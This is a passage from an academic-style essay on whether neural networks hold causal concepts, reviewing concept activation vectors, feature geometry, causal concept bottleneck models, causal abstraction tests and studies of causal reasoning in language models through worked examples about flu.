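| Both / inflammation only / cough only / neither | 63 / 12 / 5 / 20 | 63 / 12 / 5 / 20 | 63 / 12 / 5 / 20 |
| Inflamed airways after do(C = 0) | 75 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Coughs after do(I = 0) | 20 | 68 | 68 |

A million notes would make the same four proportions more precise, but they would still fit all three columns. A CAV made from these notes can't distinguish between the columns either, even if the network has learned the direction of causation from other texts.

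Labelled interventions would help show which feature causes the other. If doctors gave a cough suppressant to 20 patients chosen at random, we would expect about 15 of them to have inflamed airways if inflammation causes coughing, and 7 or 8 if coughing causes inflammation. To rule out a hidden cause of both, the doctors would need a second group whose inflammation they treated. The set would also have to mark which patients were treated. Otherwise, a patient with inflammation who was given the suppressant would look like any other patient with inflammation and no cough, and adding her would only distort the proportions.

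Background assumptions can sometimes replace an experiment. The simplest is about timing, such as assuming that inflammation always starts before coughing. Another concerns a third variable. Suppose patients in dusty rooms cough more because of the dust but have inflamed airways no more often than other patients. If coughing caused inflammation, we would expect more inflammation in the dusty rooms, so the notes are evidence against that explanation. This assumes that dust has no opposite effect on the airways that cancels out the effect of coughing, and it does not rule out a hidden cause.

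This result supports the theory-theory more firmly than the argument about weighted sums does, because adding a unit, a dimension or a curve can't supply information that the examples lack.

### What concept activation vectors pick up in practice

So far we have assumed that a direction at least represents the feature it is labelled with. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption for CAVs in *Explaining Explainability* and found three ways it can fail.

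One way is through the contrast set. They trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin and made CAVs for signs that doctors look for, using 70 images per sign. With random photographs as the contrast, the classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. With photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent, but the CAVs for signs with opposite meanings often resembled each other more than they resembled any other CAV. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and a cosine of zero or less with every other. This pattern disappeared when random photographs were the contrast.

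Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the opposite signs resembled each other because they shared a contrast set. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose activations are measured from the overall average, and **p**, **q** and **n** are the average activations for images with regular structures, irregular structures and no structures. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the difference-of-means directions are **p** − **n** and **q** − **n**. Their dot product is **n** · **n** = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. They are similar only because both point away from the images with no structures. With random images as the contrast, **n** would be close to zero and so would the cosine.

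The TCAV scores showed no sign of this. Many were consistent from layer to layer, and the irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. This is worrying for a user who relies on her own knowledge to interpret the labels, as TCAV requires, because the explanation matched what she already believed.

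The melanoma network is probably not an isolated case. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), earlier work found that importance scores can shift substantially after small changes to a concept's examples. These findings support Murphy and Medin's point about similarity, since which shared properties count depends partly on the contrast set. But they don't show that the problem is a lack of causal information, and a better choice of images might solve much of it.

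CAVs can also disagree between layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two of them consistent if adding the first to one layer's activations has exactly the effect of adding the second to a later layer's:

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

where f is the part of the network between the layers. They prove that this can hold for every input only if f is linear, apart from a part that repeats itself at intervals of exactly v₁. Neural networks are very unlikely to meet that condition.

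To measure how much this matters, they checked whether each layer's TCAV score was above or below the average for random CAVs. If the share of layers above is s, the consistency score is |2(s − 0.5)|. It is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the average, 0.5 when three-quarters do and 0 when they split evenly. The mean was 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.841 for networks trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, but 14 per cent of the scores for ImageNet and 23 per cent of those for the shapes were 0.5 or lower. In one case, the TCAV score for the second-to-last layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" more likely, while the scores for earlier layers suggested that they made no difference. The classifiers detected stripes with over 96 per cent accuracy in every layer tested.

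Differences between layers should be expected under either theory of concepts. Later layers contain combinations that earlier ones have not yet computed, so the same label can pick out different things. Nicolson and colleagues sensibly recommend making CAVs for several layers, but the analyst must still decide what to do when the results conflict.

The third problem is that a concept's direction can also pick up a correlated concept, as it did with the red and green bars in the CaCE experiments. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks to recognise striped triangles among other shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and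 colleagues inferred that it probably did not use colour. That doesn't quite follow, since a network could recognise every triangle by its shape and still use red as extra evidence. Changing the colours of the shapes and checking whether the network's output changes would settle this.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes separating correlated concepts by training CAVs with a penalty for not being at right angles to one another. Its results suggest that an analyst can then add or remove one concept without affecting those correlated with it. This would be a clear improvement if the direction for flu had also picked up winter. But flu is also correlated with fever, because it causes fever. Someone who imagines a patient without the virus should usually imagine her without the fever too, though it may still be winter. The penalty treats both correlations alike, and the analyst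 needs to know what causes what to decide which one to keep, so this finding supports the theory-theory's challenge.

### Circles, curves and spokes

Some concepts need more than one dimension. The best-known examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) are the days of the week, which form a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it either into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like separate units for each breed of dog.

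A circle passes both tests. Put Monday at angle 0 and space the other days evenly. The coordinates of day k are then

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on the first coordinate, so that direction alone can't distinguish them. With both coordinates, a network can get from Monday to Wednesday by rotating two-sevenths of the way around the circle. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for this kind of addition.

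The circles do little to undermine the view that directions capture concepts. Monday scores 1 along its own direction and no other day scores above 0.62, so seven directions are enough to detect seven days. Considered one by one, the directions leave out the order of the days. Engels and colleagues themselves describe the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions.

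Other work has found curves that represent quantities. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a model that has to decide where to break a line represents the relevant count on a curve that ripples through several dimensions. The ripples keep nearby numbers distinguishable without a separate dimension for each. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) goes further and calls purely linear representations "often an inadequate abstraction", though it studied only numerical settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving a model's activations along such curves changed its behaviour, which suggests that the curves are not just an artefact of the plotting method.

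These shapes can mean less than they seem to. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. If they did, late Monday evening might lie partway towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much as times of day did. They then pushed the activations halfway towards the next or previous day and had the model predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

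Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. When a text said that a flight left sometimes on one day and sometimes on another, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They acknowledge that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might differ. But their result is a reason not to assume that every smooth surface fitted to activations is part of the concept.

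A curve need not contain any causal knowledge, even if the model uses it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle of months by a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are. They prove that this regularity produces the circle in models of word vectors, and their predictions match the representations in large language models. The circle survives even if no sentence in the training text mentions two months together. They show that this can happen when a hidden variable controls how often words occur together. For months, that variable might be the time of year, which affects how often people write about snow as well as about January.

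That last finding is the most interesting for a theory-theorist, because a common cause can leave a visible trace in the geometry. But a model can carry that trace without representing the cause as a cause. A model that treated snow as the cause of January would have the same circle. Circles and curves therefore show that one dimension is too few, but an analyst could accept them all without accepting the theory-theory.

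### Directions that change with the context

A larger difficulty for a fixed direction is that its meaning can change while the model is in use. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 that separates true answers from false ones, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The direction worked well until they told the model that it was opposite day. After a few exchanges, the false answers scored higher than the true ones.

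The direction Lampinen and colleagues had found might have represented only the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new classifier to work on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. They then replayed a conversation about whether a model is conscious and one in which a model claims to be a god. The scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. They think the model may be playing a role suggested by the conversation, which would explain why the scores for unrelated facts changed little.

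The effect of pushing along a direction varies too. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four families of language models. For a small push, they show that the change in the probability of words related to the concept is a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output at all.
- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept. It is low if the related words are very unlikely, and also if they are already almost certain.
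- Alignment is how well the changes in the output match the words for the concept.

A model might represent flu very clearly while completing a sentence about train times, but a push towards flu would have little effect if no word about illness could plausibly come next. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. With low alignment, the push could make the concept less likely. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to the 2.5 per cent of words that were already most likely.

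Shafran and Geva also improved steering by training probes only on the directions to which the output was sensitive. Median steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3 per cent. Some of the earlier steering failures were therefore due to the probes. But the best direction for promoting a concept still varied across contexts, and Shafran and Geva conclude that a concept's causal influence is not a property of the direction itself.

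*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares a word's representation in a neutral context with its representations in other contexts, and finds that contexts shift different words in different directions and by different amounts. This result fits the strong version of the theory-theory, on which a concept depends on its role in a larger system, but it also fits much weaker views. A model that had learned only which words go together would presumably show similar shifts. People's judgements also depend on context. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which people classified the same object differently when they imagined a different use for it, and judged different examples typical in different situations. Prototype theorists have accommodated those results for decades by letting context change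 the weights of features.

The changes would support the theory-theory in particular only if they followed what causes what. *Context Is King* (2026) sets out a related test, in which a prompt states a new order for familiar things, such as weekdays that begin with Wednesday and then Monday, without giving any examples. The test is whether the arrangement of the activations follows that order. If the prompt stated causes instead of an order, the test would be close to Rehder's experiment with shrimp.

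Another test could use notes about patients with flu. Suppose one note says that a patient's fever went away because she took ibuprofen, and another says that a patient's fever went away without treatment. Both patients now have a normal temperature, so a probe for fever should give both notes a low score. But only the second note gives much reason to think that the infection is over and the cough will soon stop. If a model has learned what causes the fever, steering it towards "no fever" should lower the probability it gives to a cough when the fever went away without treatment, but hardly change it when the note mentions the drug. Neither Shafran and Geva's open-ended prompts nor Lampinen and colleagues' conversations varied causes in this way, so the changes they found could come from causal knowledge or from having learned which words occur together.

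## Can a causal graph over concepts supply what single effects leave out?

Someone who knows that ibuprofen lowers a fever without affecting the virus will expect the patient to keep coughing. She couldn't learn this from a list of causal concept effects, because each effect relates one concept to the network's prediction and none relates the fever to the virus. A causal graph over the concepts can include that relation. Some researchers build such a graph into a network, some attach one to an existing network, and others test whether a network's computation follows one.

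### Building the graph into a network

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "fever" and "cough", from its input, and then predicts the answer from those concepts. A user who spots a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and see how the answer changes.

Most of these models treat every concept as a direct cause of the answer. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this can mislead people. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a user might conclude that coughing less would lower her risk of cancer. Their own model, C²BM, arranges the concepts in a causal graph. Experts can supply the graph, or software can build it:

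1. A language model proposes concepts and another model labels the examples, unless the data already have labels.
2. A search algorithm starts with no links and keeps adding the link that most improves the fit to the data. It then removes links as long as that improves the fit. Where the data fit both directions equally well, it leaves the link without an arrowhead.
3. For each link without an arrowhead, a language model reads relevant documents and decides whether changing the first concept would change the second, the reverse, or neither. It answers ten times, and the most common answer counts. If the answer is "neither", the link goes.

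The hundred flu notes could not show whether inflammation causes coughing or the reverse, and the search algorithm has the same limit. The language model supplies the missing background assumptions.

C²BM makes its predictions along the arrows. It predicts the concepts without causes directly from the input, and every other concept from its causes. In a small model of lung disease called Asia, for example, the score for breathlessness is

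θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × (tuberculosis or lung cancer)

Another network sets θ₁ and θ₂ for each patient from a summary of the patient's input. If a doctor corrects the concept "smoker", the change passes to bronchitis and lung cancer, and from there to breathlessness. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the correction would affect only the final answer.

De Felice and colleagues tested C²BM on nine datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 2.2 percentage points below that of an ordinary network without concepts to 2.9 points above it. The true graph is known for six of the datasets, so they could count the mistaken links. The table shows the five of these whose graphs have more than one link.

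| Dataset | True links | Mistakes if every concept points to the answer | Mistakes after the search | Mistakes after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (cars) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The search accounted for most of the accuracy, except on the Sachs dataset. For Sachs, De Felice and colleagues gave the language model documents that included the paper the dataset came from. Without any documents, the graph had 12 mistakes instead of 7.

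To test interventions, De Felice and colleagues invented a biased hiring rule for photographs of celebrities. Attractive people counted as qualified, and the model had to hire qualified people with pointy noses. When they fixed the value of "qualified", the causal concept effect of attractiveness on hiring was 0.0 per cent in C²BM, compared with 21.9 per cent in a linear bottleneck model. The zero follows from the design, because the only path from "attractive" to "hired" runs through "qualified". However, the photograph also determines the weights in the hiring equation, so a change to the face could still affect the decision.

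Those weights are only loosely constrained. In one published example, C²BM predicts that a patient has lung cancer, gives "tuberculosis or lung cancer" a negative weight and predicts that she is not breathless. The arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to breathlessness is correct, but a doctor would expect lung cancer to make breathlessness more likely.

De Felice and colleagues also prove that C²BM can approximate any function from inputs to answers, whatever its graph. When they corrupted the graph by flipping, adding and removing links, accuracy hardly changed. On Asia it was 71.8 per cent with 5 per cent of the links altered and 70.2 per cent with a corruption rate of 100 per cent. They present this as robustness, which is useful in a product, but it also means that accurate predictions are no evidence that the graph is right. A wrong arrow should cause more errors when someone corrects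 a concept, but this test covered only ordinary predictions.

### Attaching a graph to a finished network

A hospital that already has a network may not want to replace it with a C²BM. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network unchanged and adds two components before it. The first is a structural causal model of the concepts. The second is a map that turns a set of concept values, plus everything the concepts leave out, into an input such as a photograph, which the network then classifies.

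Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency. For an input x with the answer ŷ, it is the probability that changing a concept would have been enough to produce a different answer:

P(answer would be ŷ′ under do(concept = new value) | x, ŷ)

Bjøru and colleagues trained a network to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. In their causal graph, age affects grey hair and glasses. The network correctly classified one woman as young. To test how it would have classified her if she had been old, they used an image generator to make four older versions of her, one for each combination of grey hair and glasses. The network classified the version with neither as young and the other three as old. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair or glasses if she had been old.

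Their causal model gives the share of people whose hair responds to age and gender in each possible way:

| Type of person | Share |
|---|---|
| Never has grey hair | 77.4% |
| Has grey hair only if male and old | 15.1% |
| Has grey hair only if old | 7.1% |
| Has grey hair if male or old | 0.3% |
| Always has grey hair | 0.1% |

A young woman without grey hair can't belong to the last type. Of the others, the third and fourth would give her grey hair in old age, so the probability of grey hair is (7.1 + 0.3) / 99.9, or about 7.4 per cent. Glasses raise the total to 12.1 per cent. So if she had been old, the network would probably still have classified her as young.

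A method that treated the concepts as independent would put this probability at zero, because changing her age would not change her hair or add glasses. The graph made less difference over larger groups. For young women without make-up whom the network classified as unattractive, adding make-up had a probability of sufficiency of 0.410, compared with 0.353 when Bjøru and colleagues ignored the effects of make-up on the look of the nose and eyebrows.

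Bjøru and colleagues also compared their results with TCAV. For women, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for "attractive", but adding them to a young woman's face was enough to change the answer only 3.4 per cent of the time. The two numbers measure different things, since TCAV ignores the size of each change. The researchers suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows may also have influenced the TCAV score.

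These explanations all assume that the concepts in the graph are independent of everything it leaves out, that the image generator changes only what it is supposed to, and that the graph is correct. Bjøru and colleagues checked the generator by looking at its images, and admit that the ones with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the answers. An algorithm found the graph's links and a language model chose most of their directions, but the researchers made age and gender independent. The two are correlated in CelebA, but they judged this to be an accident of which photographs it contains.

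As with luck and degrees in the CV example, even the right graph doesn't determine the answer for one person. If half of young people and half of old people wear glasses, growing old might change nobody's habits or everybody's. These two possibilities give opposite answers for each person. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge this problem and calculate the range of answers that fit their data. For the woman in the photograph, the range was narrow, from 12.1 to 13.8 per cent.

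### Looking for a graph inside the network

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. The hypothesis is an algorithm written as a causal graph, and the test is whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a small network decides whether a patient needs a bed. Its inputs are fever, cough and "elderly", each of which is 1 or 0. We suspect that it first works out whether the patient has flu:

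flu = fever and cough

bed = flu and elderly

The network's middle layer has two units. The first, h₁, is the larger of 0 and fever + cough − 1, and the second, h₂, is 1 for elderly patients. The network predicts a bed if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.5. To test the hypothesis, we can use an interchange intervention, which copies part of the computation from one input to another:

1. Choose two notes. Ann is elderly and has a fever but no cough. Dan is young and has both symptoms. The network predicts that neither needs a bed.
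2. Run the algorithm on Ann's note, but replace her value for "flu", 0, with Dan's, 1. Since she is elderly, the answer changes to "bed".
3. Run the network on Dan's note and record h₁, which is 1.
4. Run the network on Ann's note, but replace her h₁ with Dan's. The sum is now 2, and the network predicts a bed.
5. Compare the two answers. Here they match.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of notes. The share of pairs for which the answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

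The test can distinguish algorithms that always agree on ordinary notes. A rival hypothesis is that the network first checks whether an elderly patient has a cough, and then whether she also has a fever. Both algorithms give the same answer for all eight possible notes, so the causal concept effects of fever, cough and age are also the same. Ann has a fever, while Eve is elderly and has a cough but no fever. If we copy Eve's value for "elderly with a cough" to Ann, the rival algorithm predicts a bed. But the network's middle layer has the same activations, (0, 1), for both women, so copying them changes nothing and the network still predicts no bed. This shows that the rival hypothesis is wrong, which no list of single effects could have done.

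Real networks rarely have one unit for each variable. Suppose a second network stores the same information in two mixed units:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂) / √2

u₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / √2

It predicts a bed if √2 × u₁ is more than 1.5. The table shows what happens when we copy different parts of Dan's activations to Ann.

| Copied from Dan to Ann | Ann's new (u₁, u₂) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.71, −0.71) | No bed |
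| u₁ | (0.71, −0.71) | No bed |
| u₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | No bed |
| The mixture (u₁ + u₂) / √2, which equals h₁ | (1.41, 0) | Bed |

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such mixtures. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space. It rotates the activations of both inputs, copies some coordinates from one to the other and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's more often, while the network's weights stay fixed.

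In this example, DAS would find the direction (0.71, 0.71) for flu, which a defender of directions can reasonably claim as a success. But the interchange test also shows how the direction contributes to the prediction, which a probe alone would not show.

### When the test becomes too easy

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer. Another is that each layer can produce every possible answer if someone sets its activations to the right values.

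The small network shows why this happens. The rival hypothesis failed because the middle layer did not distinguish Ann from Eve. Suppose the layer had a third unit that took a slightly different value for every note but had no effect on the rest of the network. An unrestricted map could use that unit to identify the note, calculate the rival algorithm's answer, and set h₁ and h₂ to produce it. The rival would then pass every test, even though the network never used the third unit.

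Sutter and colleagues show that trained maps can do something similar in practice. They tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm matched untrained models with random weights in 100 per cent of tests. It also matched two small trained models that could not do the task, though less closely.

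The linear maps were more informative. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis here, but that they can't justify the preference formally. The linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

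One reply is therefore to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support. It reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. But *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can join unrelated features to imitate a variable that the network doesn't have. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with linear maps more flexible than rotations, but rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

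A better reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that captures how the model represents the order of names should work whichever names are used. This is a reasonable requirement for any explanation, though it leaves open how different the new inputs have to be.

Even when a network passes the test, several maps can connect the same algorithm to it, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under matching interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is. Someone who wants to find FLU in one place may therefore have to choose among several equally good candidates.

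### Whose graph is it?

A causal graph in an explanation could describe the world, the training data, what the user believes or what the network does. De Felice and colleagues call a model causally transparent if its user can understand how its decisions depend on one another, and causally reliable if those dependencies match the ones in the world. A model that uses a digit's shape and colour to decide whether it is odd could be transparent, but it wouldn't be reliable, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd.

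Conversely, the graph can be right about the world while the network relies on a link that the graph leaves out, as another of their experiments shows. They trained C²BM and several other models on handwritten digits in which every odd digit was green and every even digit was red or blue. The search algorithm found a link between colour and oddness, but the language model correctly removed it, so the final graph has an arrow to oddness from the number and none from colour. In the test images, however, every even digit was green, and C²BM failed along with the others because the part of it that reads the image had learned to rely on colour.

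Suppose this model reads a green 4 as a 9 because every green digit in training was odd. It would then explain that the digit is odd because it is a 9. Painting the digit red might change the answer, but nobody would guess this from the graph. When De Felice and colleagues supplied the correct number, about 90 per cent of the answers were right, so most of the errors came from the step before the graph. Measuring a causal concept effect by repainting the digits could have revealed the problem without a graph.

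Bjøru and colleagues intend their graph to describe the world and keep it separate from the network. This avoids the green 4 problem, because the actual network classifies the edited photographs. But their probabilities combine facts about the network with assumptions about people. In their causal model, 92.5 per cent of women would never have grey hair, which may be roughly true of women in celebrity photographs but not of women in general. If every woman in the model went grey with age, the probability for the young woman would rise from 12.1 per cent to 100 per cent, even though the network had not changed. An auditor who wants to know only about the network should therefore look at the four edited photographs and their classifications.

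The user's beliefs matter too. Bjøru and colleagues recommend a graph as detailed as the user's understanding of the world. They assume this understanding may be imprecise but is not false. A doctor who wrongly believed that cold air causes flu would misread an explanation based on a graph in which a virus causes flu, even if the numbers were accurate.

Causal abstraction is the only one of these methods that tests whether the network itself implements the graph. But the arrows in its graph represent steps in a computation, which may not match the order of causes in the world. In the algorithm for hospital beds, an arrow runs from cough to flu, while in a person's theory of flu it runs from flu to cough. A graph can therefore describe the network perfectly and still be a poor theory of the disease. To find a theory of flu inside a network, researchers would have to test an algorithm in which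 the virus causes the symptoms, using questions that require such an algorithm, such as whether ibuprofen will stop the cough.

### What the graphs still lack

C²BM comes closest in form to the concepts that theory-theorists describe. Like the graphs in the causal-model theory of categories, its graph links features by cause and effect, and the model uses these links when someone corrects a concept. Causal abstraction provides better evidence about what a network does, but it can equally well confirm an algorithm that has nothing to do with causes in the world.

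Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, use a scheme in which a full scientific explanation connects data and individual things to kinds, such as zebras, and includes a theory of how the kinds are related. They say that earlier explanations of networks had everything but the theory. C²BM adds some relations between kinds, but the reasons for those relations remain in the documents that the language model read.

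Someone who thinks a virus causes coughing usually expects some process in between, even if she can't describe it. C²BM can include a mediator such as inflammation if the data have labels for it. But every concept in the graph needs labels, so there is no obvious place for an essence placeholder, the "whatever it is" that flu patients have in common. The graph-building method also assumes that no hidden cause affects several concepts at once, but doctors looking for the cause of flu before 1933 had this sort of cause in mind. De Felice and colleagues leave such causes to future work.

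C²BM also can't revise its graph by itself. Training changes the weights but not the arrows in the graph. If an antiviral drug cured patients' infections but left their coughs unchanged, a doctor might doubt that the virus was causing the coughs. C²BM could learn new weights from those patients, but someone would have to notice the conflict and build a new graph.

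## Do neural networks have concepts that depend on causal knowledge?

A network may lack the kind of theory that a doctor revises when she changes her mind about what causes the coughs. If it recognises flu only by how closely a note resembles earlier flu notes, a direction or a set of typical notes can describe it faithfully. The word "flu" is then the misleading part of the explanation, because it suggests that the network has the doctor's causal concept.

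Suppose a hospital's network scores patients' notes by whether they mention a fever and a cough, and its developers label the direction it uses for this "flu". Cara has both symptoms, but a test has shown she doesn't have the virus. A nurse who reads that the network relies on "flu" will expect Cara to get a low score, but the network will give her a high one. Relabelling the direction "fever and cough" would fix the explanation without mentioning any causes. If another network lowers its score after a negative test and predicts that an antiviral drug will help with both symptoms, "flu" is a fair label. But describing the direction alone would then leave out much of what the network does with the concept.

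The right form of explanation depends on what knowledge the network has and whether it uses that knowledge for the predictions being explained. For example, a language model might answer exam questions about viruses correctly. But after a hospital adapts it to predict which patients need a bed, it might instead rely on a few words that are common in the notes of very sick people.

### When two causes share an effect

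Flu and smoking both cause coughs. If a patient has a cough and we learn that she smokes, flu becomes less likely, because smoking may already account for the cough. This is called explaining away. Someone who knew only that flu, smoking and coughs tend to go together might conclude instead that smoking makes flu more likely. The inference depends on the direction of causation. Flu causes both fever and cough, so learning that a patient has one makes the other more likely.

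Rehder's formula extends to this case. With n causes present, the probability of a cough is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose half of all patients have flu and half smoke, independently of each other, and take m = 0.8 and b = 0.1. A cough then has a probability of 0.10 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and 0.964 with both. For a patient who coughs, the probability of flu is

non-smoker: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) = 0.89

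smoker: 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54

The difference, 0.35, measures the amount of explaining away.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four language models with 48 undergraduates from a 2017 study by Rehder and Michael Waldmann. Participants read, for example, that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, with a short reason for each link. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of these three conditions was, given some information about the others. The eleven kinds of question had versions about sociology, the weather and the economy. Some participants read instead that urbanisation causes *low* mobility, which made it harder to rely on what they already believed.

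The second column of the table shows how well the answers correlated with people's. The third shows how well the answers correlated with the predictions of a causal graph with four adjustable numbers.

| | Correlation with people | Correlation with causal graph | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.78 | Weak |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | Stronger than people's |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | Strongest |
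| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | None |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | None |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, as someone relying on association would. These are old models, and most newer ones do better. Dettki (2025) reports in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* that 27 of 30 entries showed explaining away, which means rating one cause of an effect as less likely once the other is known to be present. Some entries, though, are GPT-5 models with different settings. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models most. For example, it raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and people's from 0.34 to 0.85.

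*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), a larger follow-up with more than 20 models, found that most models explained away much more than people, who scored about 0.1. Unlike most models, people also treated one cause as evidence for the other when they knew nothing about the effect, even though the task described the causes as independent.

The models don't necessarily reason better than people. Suppose a person thinks that each stated cause produces a cough with probability only 0.5 and that other causes do so with probability 0.4. By the same calculation, the probability of flu is 0.64 for a non-smoker with a cough and 0.55 for a smoker with a cough, a difference of 0.09. So someone who expects many unmentioned causes should explain away only weakly. When Dettki and colleagues fitted numbers to the answers, unmentioned causes got more weight for people than for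 most models, and the prompts never said whether to consider such causes. Considering them is reasonable, since flu and smoking are not the only causes of coughs, but it doesn't justify treating independent causes as related, as people did.

These studies are limited as tests of the theory-theory mainly because the prompt states the causal links. Rehder's students were also told the links when they read about shrimp, but they were asked what belonged to a category, and the models were not. The results show that many language models can use a causal graph they are given, but not that a model's concept of flu already includes one.

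### Chickens, worms and mops

Fewer researchers have tested how language models categorise. In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues gave GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, stories from earlier experiments on essentialism. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the one most people gave. On Keil's transformation stories, a smaller version of GPT-3 was correct 49 per cent of the time and BLOOM 42 per cent. On Gelman and Wellman's stories about animals that grow up among another species, the figures were 19 and 40 per cent.

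GPT-3 did better when the story mentioned what a thing was for, so Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with a larger version. In one story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken but doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to say the thing had become what the scientists intended, while changing its appearance added only 11 points. For BLOOM, purpose added 15 points and appearance had no clear effect. In later experiments, what a thing was made of mattered more than its appearance but less than its purpose.

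This looks like essentialism, but the researchers had chosen each thing's purpose by asking GPT-3 what the thing was for and using its most common answer, so GPT-3 may just have associated decomposing organic matter with worms. But simple word-matching should have made appearance matter more, because the sentence about appearance contained the word "chicken". The stories also did not test whether GPT-3 represented a thing's purpose as the cause of its other features, which is half of what essentialism claims.

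No one seems to have repeated these transformation tasks on current models. The existing results are for GPT-3 (2020) and BLOOM (2022), so they are mostly of historical interest.

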